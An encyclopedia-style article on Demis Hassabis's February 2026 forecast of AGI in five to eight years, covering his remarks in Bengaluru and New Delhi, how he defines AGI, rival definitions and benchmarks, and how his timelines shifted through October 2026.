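# Demis Hassabis's February 2026 forecast of AGI in five to eight years

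## What Hassabis said in India on 17, 18 and 19 February 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and led it until August 2026. At a session in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human, might arrive in five to eight years. During the same trip to India, he listed what current AI systems cannot yet do, proposed a test for AGI modelled on Einstein's discovery of general relativity, and predicted that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

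Hassabis made these remarks on three days in two cities, and press reports have sometimes combined them. He described the wait for AGI differently each day: "a few years" on the 17th, "five to eight years" on the 18th and "within the next five years" on the 19th.

### Hassabis, DeepMind and the summit

Hassabis came to AI through games. In *Fireside Chat*, the Indian Institute of Science's transcript of his appearance in Bengaluru, he recalled working as a teenager at the British studio Bullfrog on *Theme Park*, a simulation game with AI at its core, and deciding on a career in AI at about 16. He later took a doctorate at University College London and studied memory and imagination in the brain, partly because machines were so bad at both. According to Gizmodo, he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014.

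Hassabis's best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had been trying to do this for about fifty years. He and his colleague John Jumper presented the second version in 2020, and researchers have since used it to predict the structure of virtually all of the roughly 200 million known proteins. The two men shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The other half went to David Baker for designing proteins by computer.

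In India Hassabis spoke as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he no longer holds. Google announced on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026) that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over running it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis advises on models and research and still leads Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", and by October he was speaking of two to three years.

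Hassabis travelled to India for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul and Paris hosted the next two. New Delhi was the first host in the Global South. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) put the attendance at more than 20 heads of state and government, 60 ministers and 500 leading figures from AI companies, universities and charities. The event was scheduled for 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre. The organisers set aside the 18th for a research meeting, as IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* shows, and the 19th and 20th for the summit proper. Hassabis spoke at both. The Bengaluru event, on the 17th, was a university conversation.

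### Some terms from machine learning

Much of what Hassabis said concerned large language models, the kind of system behind Google's Gemini and other chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the network's weights. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A program then compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this across an enormous amount of text. They then train the network further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task many times and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. People in the field, including Hassabis, call the resulting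 large, general-purpose network a foundation model because developers can build many different products on it.

After that the weights normally stay fixed. A released model can still work with new material, such as a question, a document or a page of search results, without changing its weights, as long as the material fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can process at one time. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end, so nothing written later has affected the weights. Although the cutoff is a nuisance for most users, the test that Hassabis proposed depends on it, since a developer could set the cutoff just before a famous discovery and see whether the model makes the discovery by itself.

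### 17 February: the conversation in Bengaluru

At the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis spoke with the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, in a discussion moderated by Varun Mayya. The institute published a transcript that it said had undergone "minimal editing". They spent much of the hour on drug discovery, game design and scientific taste, meaning the sense of which problems are worth working on. Hassabis said taste was probably the hardest thing in science for a machine to mimic.

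Mayya then asked which capability would make him say that AGI had arrived. Hassabis replied that throughout his twenty to thirty years of work he had defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". He said today's systems fell short in true creativity, continued learning and long-term planning. They were also inconsistent. They could win gold medals on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but could still fail at fairly simple mathematics when someone phrased the question in a certain way. He said a true general intelligence should not be "a jagged intelligence like that".

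In the same answer, Hassabis then suggested a test, which was to train an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of, say, 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity as Einstein did. He thought this would be possible eventually, but that current systems clearly could not do it. He said "we are still a few years away from that", without specifying how many.

In the transcript, Einstein arrives at general relativity "in 1950". The year should be 1915, when he completed the theory. The error most likely came from the transcription, since "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse by ear and the text has other slips of this kind. The proposal makes no sense with the wrong date, which stretches a gap of four years to thirty-nine.

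Hassabis returned to general intelligence several times in the second half of the event. He said that roughly half of his staff worked on Google's immediate needs and half on research that might produce results in eighteen months, two years or longer. He saw the two as compatible because he thought foundation models such as Gemini were on "the shortest path to AGI". An audience member asked why anyone should want a machine intelligence similar to our own. Hassabis replied that the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so its abilities are the natural yardstick. He added that one general system that transfers to many specialised jobs is probably cheaper to develop than hundreds of separate ones.

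In the most technical exchange, a questioner asked how foundation models deal with the selective, associative way people remember. Hassabis replied, in essence, that they deal with it badly. He compared the context window to human working memory, only vastly larger. Gemini's holds a million tokens, the small fragments into which a model's input is divided. But this is a brute-force solution, because about twenty minutes of video fills a million tokens, most of them irrelevant, and searching through them all takes a lot of computation. People remember the few moments that matter and forget the rest. Hassabis said that forgetting is perhaps one of the things AI still lacks, and that his researchers were looking at ways for a system to judge how useful a memory would be when storing it.

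### 18 February: "five to eight years"

On Wednesday 18 February, Hassabis made the forecast at the research symposium in New Delhi. AI Spectrum India names the moderator as Balaraman Ravindran, head of the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The fullest quotation is in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026), which reports Hassabis as saying that the world was at "a threshold moment", with AGI "on the horizon, maybe in the next five to eight years".

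He seems to have said this at the start. CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI* places the sentence 48 seconds into a video by the broadcaster Firstpost. Dataquest's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* lists the "threshold moment" among the opening addresses, before a keynote session in which he discussed the technical gaps. Dataquest's version of the quotation is tidier than Panda's and gives no number of years.

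Panda's article also seems to misdate the speech, putting it on Tuesday, the day of the Bengaluru conversation. It paraphrases the forecast as AGI "by the end of the decade", but five to eight years from February 2026 is 2031 to 2034.

The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026) quotes him at length on three of the gaps. The first was continual learning. After training, today's systems are "kind of frozen and then put out into the world", whereas he wanted systems that keep learning from experience and adapt to the person and the task. The second was planning. He said current systems can plan over short periods but cannot plan over years the way people do. The third, which he called "probably one of the biggest issues", was consistency. Here he repeated the Olympiad example from the day before and again used the word "jagged".

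Creativity, which came first on the Bengaluru list, is missing from this one. Hassabis is unlikely to have changed his mind about it overnight. According to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, he also mentioned creativity in Delhi, but as part of the definition of AGI.

Hassabis also described how he expected AGI to come about. Foundation models would learn something like a model of how the world works from all the information already available, and reinforcement learning and planning would be added on top. Another speaker at the symposium, Yann LeCun of New York University and the company AMI Labs, said that large language models remain far from human-level intelligence. Like Hassabis, he named weak long-term planning and the lack of lasting memory among the reasons, but he proposed a shift to "world models" instead, systems that simulate how an environment changes in response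 to actions.

### 19 February: "within the next five years"

On Thursday Hassabis gave a keynote at the summit itself, in a fifteen-minute slot that began at 13:30. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) has the full text. He called 2026 another threshold moment and repeated that AGI was on the horizon, but this time he said it was "maybe within the next five years".

Taken literally, the two forecasts overlap only at five years, which was the earliest date in Wednesday's range and the latest in Thursday's. Hassabis neither mentioned nor explained the change. He said "maybe" before both figures and may simply have rounded in a 15-minute speech, so it would be rash to conclude that he had revised his estimate. Digital Watch's summary of the speech, printed above the transcript, omits the "maybe" and describes AGI as "likely to appear" within five years.

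Hassabis made the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in this speech. He expected AGI to bring "something like 10 times the impact" at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. He repeated the comparison shortly afterwards at a round table of chief executives with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) times at 14:00 to 16:00. There he multiplied the two figures to get "kind of 100 times the impact". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the comparison a few minutes later and credited Hassabis.

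Hassabis also gave the BBC an interview during the summit. Bernama's account of it, *Google's AI Boss Calls for More Research on Threats Posed by AI* (2026), covers the dangers of AI and what governments should do about them.

### Where he proposed the Einstein test

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* places the Einstein test at the New Delhi summit, evidently in error. A few lines before the proposal, it quotes Hassabis as saying "My definition of AGI has never changed". That exact sentence is in the Bengaluru transcript, at the start of the answer that ends with the 1911 proposal.

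In the documents, Hassabis proposes the test only in Bengaluru on 17 February. It does not appear in the transcript of his keynote on the 19th or in his remarks at the round table. The evidence for the 18th is thinner because the press printed only extracts of that session. Panda, The Tribune, Outlook Business and IANS quote or paraphrase him on AGI, and none mentions Einstein, but he may have repeated the idea in a passage that no reporter used.

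The details of the test have also changed in retelling. In Bengaluru, the cutoff was 1911 and the target was general relativity. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an October article in Chinese on his newer and shorter forecast, described the February proposal as a cutoff of 1901 followed by the papers Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

The mix-up over where Hassabis spoke also affects how readers understand his forecast. The only timing he gave for the Einstein test was "a few years", but a reader who believes that he said everything on one stage will naturally conclude that he expected a machine to pass it in five to eight years. That inference is fair, because he called the test "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system".

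## What Hassabis means by artificial general intelligence

Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, which he admitted in Bengaluru was a "high bar". A month earlier, at Davos, he had stressed the word "all", as Kantrowitz reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026). He meant it to include the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, not just solve an equation or prove somebody else's conjecture.

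Hassabis bases this standard on the human brain, though each step of his argument can be disputed. He reasons that the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, so a machine must be able to do whatever that kind of brain can do, and being economically useful is not enough.

### The brain as the only known example

In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis called the brain "the only existence proof we have" of general intelligence. The term comes from mathematics, where an existence proof shows that at least one thing of a given kind exists. Brains are physical objects, so if a brain can be generally intelligent, perhaps a machine can be too.

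The word "only" is more contentious. In Bengaluru Hassabis ruled out other animals because their prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, is too small. He also has to rule out today's AI systems, and does so because they lack abilities that people have. But that assumes a general intelligence needs those abilities, which is what the argument was meant to show. Someone who thinks language models are already general in their own way would reply that there are now two examples.

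Even if the brain is the only example of general intelligence, it shows only that general intelligence can come with the human set of abilities, not that it must. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), researchers at Hassabis's own laboratory, accept this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where they consider it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. Hassabis's best answer is the one he gave in Bengaluru, that the human set is the only one we know of. As long as nobody can tell the essential abilities from the incidental ones, requiring all of them guards against declaring AGI too early. However, the definition may exclude a machine that is general in some unfamiliar way.

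Hassabis also made a weaker, more mathematical argument in Bengaluru. He described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, after the imaginary computer Alan Turing used to show that one device can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. But an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody considers it intelligent for that reason. A better reason for taking the brain as the model is that a person, unlike a laptop, can pick up a new task without someone else writing the program. Hassabis said something close to this at Davos, where he explained that "general" means "general learning" and called learning synonymous with intelligence.

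### Whose abilities set the standard

No single person has every human ability, so "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" could mean those of a typical adult, of the best specialist in each field or of humanity as a whole. In an interview at Google's developer conference in May 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hassabis suggested the name "typical human intelligence" for what an ordinary person, or 90% of people, can do. He kept the term AGI for what the human brain can do "as an architecture", or general design. By his definition, a machine would have to show the range of the best humans in history, such as Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, who had different brains but "the same brain architecture".

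The standard is therefore one system that matches the best individual performance in every field. Hassabis's argument from the brain does not support a standard this high. Einstein and Mozart show that a human brain can reach the top of physics or music after many years of study, but not that one brain can reach the top of both. The closest equivalent in machines would be a single design that developers could train into a great physicist in one copy and a great composer in another. At Davos, Hassabis asked for one system that could "potentially" do such things in all domains. The word "potentially" may allow the system to study first, which would bring his standard closer to what brains have done.

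One of his favourite examples suggests a more modest standard, by which a person can have general intelligence without being able to compose like Mozart. As a student in the 1990s, he followed the chess matches between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he recalled being more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with a supercomputer and, with the same mind, also speak five languages, engage in politics and drive a car.

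Kantrowitz objected at Davos that a system able to do all this would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, since individual humans had done each of these things. He reserved "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His argument holds for each ability separately but not for the combination, which no human has ever had. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves the combination out of its definition and calls it a "superhuman aggregate". The Asia Business Daily misreported Hassabis in a headline as saying that AGI "must surpass human intelligence". His definition requires only that AGI match human abilities, although a machine that met this standard would surpass every individual human in breadth.

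He has been less clear about whether AGI must include physical abilities. At Davos he added "physical intelligence" to the list and mentioned elite athletes, but in Bengaluru a month later his definition covered only cognitive capabilities, and he mentioned robotics separately as a technology he was looking forward to. The brain controls the body, so the argument from the brain favours including physical intelligence. The question matters for the forecast because he said at Davos that robotics was still far from human ability.

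### Why economic usefulness is not enough

In the May 2025 interview, Hassabis called typical human ability a very important milestone for the economy and for products. But economic usefulness is not enough if the standard is everything the brain can do. Most paid work never requires a new theory of physics, so a machine could do most of it and still lack abilities that some humans have.

The right standard depends on what the definition is for. Hassabis wants to answer the scientific question of what a general intelligence is. A definition based on work is more useful to a government preparing for mass unemployment, because machines could become able to do most jobs years before one rivals Einstein.

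### Has his definition really never changed?

Hassabis's claim that his definition "has never changed" holds from May 2025 to October 2026. He gave it in nearly the same words in January, February and April 2026, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report on his October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, repeats it alongside his new forecast of two to three years. So he does not seem to have shortened his forecast by making the definition less demanding. The details did vary, such as whether physical skill counts.

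Those statements from recent interviews cover only seventeen months, so they cannot establish that Hassabis has always defined AGI this way, though he may well have. DeepMind's original plan in 2010 was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that solving intelligence meant building AGI, but the slogan does not define AGI. Other definitions were also in use around him. According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book described AGI as systems with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones, a much lower bar than matching the best humans in history.

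### Four other definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers most work, whereas Hassabis's requires all human cognitive abilities, and it is based on economic results instead of the abilities themselves. It is also stricter than his in requiring that the systems work with little supervision and that they outperform humans, whereas Hassabis requires only that they match them.

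Google DeepMind has published two AGI frameworks. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of stages. As summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it distinguishes how well a system performs (depth) from how many kinds of task it can handle (breadth).

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, proposed a way of measuring this. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults with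 at least a secondary education. They would then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The framework comes from Hassabis's laboratory and uses his wording, but it cannot fully test his definition. A representative sample of adults is unlikely to include an Einstein. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and say that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Creativity, the ability Hassabis stresses most, is not one of the ten. They consider it hard to measure objectively and cover only some of its ingredients, such as switching between ways of thinking. Many of the tests had yet to be written when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and they launched a public competition to build them.

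Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard and scored AI models against it. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They adapted their tests from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The tests cover ten abilities, worth ten points each, and leave out physical skills. A score of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

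| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026. The total is also a poor guide to how close a system is to AGI, because a system that cannot store any new memories could still score 90, though it would fall short of the pass mark of 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for stating exactly whose abilities count.

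### A theorem prover that fails a child's puzzle

By Hassabis's definition, an AI system that proves famous theorems but fails some visual puzzles that a child can do is not AGI. Solving such puzzles is a human cognitive ability, and he also requires consistency. In May 2025 he said that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, whereas an ordinary user could find one in the systems of that time within minutes. Proving the theorems would also not impress him enough if other people had posed them.

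One could object that a blind mathematician fails the same puzzles and is obviously a general intelligence. This would be a strong objection if the standard were a single person. Hassabis can answer that he is comparing the machine with the human brain as a design, which includes sight. That answer is consistent, but it again holds machines to a standard that individual people do not meet.

The system could qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter if it outperformed people at most valuable work and its blind spot seldom mattered in that work. Under the *Levels of AGI* approach, it has great depth in mathematics but less breadth. Its failures on the puzzles count against its generality, but its proofs still count as evidence of depth.

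Under Burnell and colleagues' framework, the result depends on how many puzzles the system fails. They combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty, so the system could fail a few puzzles and still beat most people on perception. If its perception score fell below the human median, they would class it as having a significant cognitive weakness, however good its proofs were.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not count such a system as AGI, and its theorems would add little to its score. Their mathematics section covers school and early university subjects up to calculus, and GPT-5 already has full marks there. A system with GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for visual processing and full marks in the other nine areas would score 94 out of 100.

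### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. By late 2025, according to Kantrowitz, Sam Altman was calling AGI "under-defined" and wishing everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" it. At Davos, Hassabis responded "absolutely not" and said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

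The most prominent claim of 2026 came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who ended a press briefing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". His other remarks were more tentative. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think it might be about this model" when asked about AGI. Reporters disagreed about whether he was speaking for the company. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman personally thought "we're there". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI itself thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and linked this to the definition in the company's charter.

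The charter's definition is also the one OpenAI's evidence fits best. The company promoted Astra as the best model at using a computer, able to work across browsers, spreadsheets and other programs and produce finished documents. That is good reason to expect it to do a lot of office work. To meet the charter's definition, it would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which does not happen on a screen. Skill with spreadsheets is little evidence that it could produce a new theory of physics. In October, after Astra's release, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away.

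## "Five to eight years" and his other dates for AGI

The forecast Hassabis made on 18 February 2026 covers February 2031 to February 2034. He qualified it with "maybe" and gave no probability. He also did not publish a calculation that derives the date from stated assumptions. The forecast was the rough personal judgement of someone who had worked towards AGI for about thirty years.

The forecast is hard to check because Hassabis gave no probability and published no model. If he had said he was 80% sure of AGI between 2031 and 2034, people could see whether about 80% of the forecasts he made with that confidence came true. But he said "maybe", so AGI in 2029 or 2037 would not show that he was wrong. A published model would also have shown which assumption changed each time he moved the date. He moved it a good deal during 2026, and readers have to piece together his reasons from interviews.

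### From 2010 to October 2026

Hassabis has often recalled that DeepMind's founders in 2010 expected AGI to take about twenty years, which would mean around 2030. His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast written at the time. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he also said that when DeepMind's first game-playing program had gone months without winning a single point at *Pong*, he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early.

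In May 2023, Hassabis told a *Wall Street Journal* conference to expect "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). He did not say how many years, and a "very general" system could still fall short of AGI.

Two of Hassabis's forecasts from 2025 are not quite consistent. In Paris he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, while Digital Watch's review of forecasts for 2025 lists a prediction of five to ten years. Both came up again at Davos on 20 January 2026, where he shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) has the transcript. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of the 50% figure, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the same half-hour he spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away".

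Five years from that day is January 2031, just after the decade ends. If he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade, half of the probability fell before his range began. He probably rounded and used "five years" and "the end of the decade" to mean much the same thing. In that case, the lower end of the range is close to his even-odds date and the upper end is a cautious, late estimate. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, a report on another interview from early 2026, presented the range as a minimum, with AGI "in five to ten years at the earliest". That cannot be right if he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2030.

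After India, he gave earlier dates. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he called AGI very likely within five years, which is a stronger claim than even odds. In the Stanford conversation in May, held the week of Google's developer conference, he expected AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", according to the automated transcript. He must have meant 2030, because he had just said that AGI was only a few years away. 澎湃新闻 later misreported this as "three to five years" with an error of at most one year. Axios (2026), in *DeepMind CEO*, reported from an interview after the same conference that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible.

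He returned to 50% in a public lecture for the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a London guild, where he expected AGI in "around four or five years" and spoke of a "50% chance of 2030", with margins of error. CEOInterviews' *The Future of AI* (2026) dates the transcript 15 July, but the lecture was probably in June, because a speaker mentions that London Tech Week is "next week". TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes an essay he published on X in July, in which he called for urgent safety measures and wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter about his Semafor interview, gives a wider range in its title.

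Hassabis gave his shortest forecast in October, in an interview with Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis now expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

In the table, quotation marks show Hassabis's own words. The other entries paraphrase him.

| Date | Words | Occasion | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
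| 2010 | About twenty years, as he later recalled | Founding of DeepMind | About 2030 |
| May 2023 | "very general systems in the next few years" | *Wall Street Journal* conference | No number given |
| 2025 | 50% by the end of the decade | Conversation in Paris | Even odds by 2030 |
| 2025 | Five to ten years | Digital Watch's review of forecasts | 2030 to 2035 |
| 20 January 2026 | "five to 10 years away" | Davos | January 2031 to January 2036 |
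| 17 February 2026 | "still a few years away" | Bengaluru | No number given |
| 18 February 2026 | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | Research symposium, New Delhi | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| 19 February 2026 | "maybe within the next five years" | Summit keynote, New Delhi | By February 2031 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | Interview | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | Stanford | 2029 to 2031 |
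| About June 2026 | "50% chance of 2030" | Information Technologists' lecture | Even odds by 2030 |
| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | Essay on X | No number given |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | *Wall Street Journal* interview | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### Whether the two Delhi forecasts conflict

Both forecasts can be true, even though the two ranges meet only at five years, because each was about what may happen. Suppose he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by February 2031, a 30% chance of arriving in the three years after that and a 20% chance of arriving later. He could then have said on Wednesday that it might come in five to eight years and on Thursday that it might come within five, without changing his mind.

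Still, someone who heard only Wednesday's forecast would plan for the early 2030s, while someone who heard only Thursday's would plan for 2030 or sooner. Thursday's fits better with what Hassabis said before and afterwards. At Davos, four weeks earlier, he had stood by even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, and he gave about the same odds in June. Those odds leave at most a 50% chance of AGI arriving in the three years he named on Wednesday. Wednesday's forecast, the most widely reported of those he gave in India, was therefore probably not a good guide to what he thought at the time.

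### How much of the change is just the passing of time

A forecast stated as a number of years from now gets shorter as time passes, even if the forecaster never changes his mind. Someone who says "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026 has named the same date twice. The size of any revision is the difference between the new forecast and the time that would have remained on the old one. About eight months passed between the New Delhi symposium and the October interview.

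| | Wait given in February | Wait left by October | Wait given in October | Real revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | 5 years | 4 years 4 months | 2 years | 2 years 4 months |
| Middle of the range | 6 years 6 months | 5 years 10 months | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Latest date | 8 years | 7 years 4 months | 3 years | 4 years 4 months |

The middle of Hassabis's range came four years closer in eight months. The passing of time accounts for only eight months of that, so on these figures he brought his date forward by more than three years.

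But "five to eight years" differed from his other February statements, and it makes the change look larger than it probably was. The Stanford forecast is a fairer comparison because he named a year there. The middle of "2030 plus or minus a year" is the middle of 2030, and the middle of the October range is April 2029. That is a revision of about a year and a quarter, which is still large for five months.

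Before that, his forecast had hardly changed. In 2025 he gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, and he repeated that estimate in January 2026 and again around June. "By 2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, but there is no sign of a real change. The expected wait shortened over that period mainly because time passed. He clearly revised his forecast between the summer and October.

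In their October coverage, Kanchwala and 澎湃新闻 both compared the new forecast with "three to five years", which they said Hassabis had given earlier in 2026. That reasonably describes his Stanford forecast, but not what he said at Davos or on 18 February. Kanchwala noticed the discrepancy and called the exact path of Hassabis's forecasts "disputed". Hassabis had also said "probably three to five years" at least once before 2026. Counted from 2025, that would mean 2028 to 2030, which includes the whole October range, so his October date was not entirely new for him, although it was earlier than any other he gave in 2026.

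### Why he shortened it

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation at Stanford. He said that AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year. So had tool use, a model's ability to operate other software such as a search engine or a program that runs code. He was persuaded by several things he had thought were "maybe a bit further out" arriving together, rather than by any single technology.

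Hassabis had already discussed agents in February, when, according to Panda's report in Business Today, he went straight from "five to eight years" to the "more autonomous, agentic AI systems" that were starting to appear. By May he had seen how useful they were. He told Axios that people could see agents "really happening now" and should imagine what they would be like in another year. Axios also attributes the forecast to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

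His experience with *Pong* may help to explain why early success mattered so much to him. The program lost 21–0 for months, then won a point, and was soon winning whole games. Hassabis concluded that "once you have something working, there's usually a way of optimizing it more." If that holds for agents, a clumsy agent that works is a much better sign than one that nearly works. But developers can tell at once from a *Pong* score whether a change has helped, and they have no such score for a new scientific theory.

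Another reason was what he called "soft self-improvement". Coding agents were making engineers much more productive, including those who build the next AI systems. He distinguished this from systems that get better on their own. At Davos he had called it "an unknown" whether AI could run the whole self-improvement cycle without a human. He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but the experiments needed in the natural sciences and the hardware needed for robots take time. In June he said AGI could come sooner if self-improvement worked and might take longer if it did not.

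In April, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻. In June, he based his estimate of four or five years partly on the money and "brain power" going into the field.

His reasons for the October revision are less clear. 澎湃新闻 cites Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one reason. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and reported in February that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a molecule attaches to a protein in the hardest cases. This is weak evidence for changing the date of AGI, because the software is a specialised tool and the funding reflects investors' expectations rather than the abilities of a general system.

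Hassabis also had reasons to speak boldly. He told Axios that some of his terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", were deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to take AI more seriously. His job also gave him a commercial interest, although he said at Davos that a slightly slower pace might be better for society. By October he had given up running Google DeepMind. Nolan reports that the August reorganisation followed model delays and several high-profile departures, but these problems at his own laboratory had not made Hassabis more cautious about the field as a whole.

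### What he still called missing

Hassabis's list of missing abilities changed much less than his date for AGI. At Davos he said there might be "one or two missing ingredients" and stressed the ability to come up with a new question or hypothesis. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". In New Delhi he listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as missing.

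In June, he expected AGI in four or five years but said that today's systems were "nowhere near" the inventiveness of the best scientists. He said "the jury's out" on whether more scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) would supply what was missing, or whether it would take one or two breakthroughs. Those breakthroughs would be as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

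It is hard to put a date on a breakthrough that nobody has made. Hassabis thinks AGI may need no more breakthroughs, and he trusts his own organisation to make any that it does need. In the interview transcribed by Versolexis, he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. That record is a good reason to expect more of them, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will come. Ten years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Hassabis was still using it as an example of the kind of advance he had in mind.

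InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the October *Wall Street Journal* interview, says he expected AGI to differ from today's models by thinking consistently and having original ideas. Both were on the list of missing abilities he gave in Bengaluru. He could reasonably bring the date forward without removing anything from that list if he thought work on those abilities was going faster.

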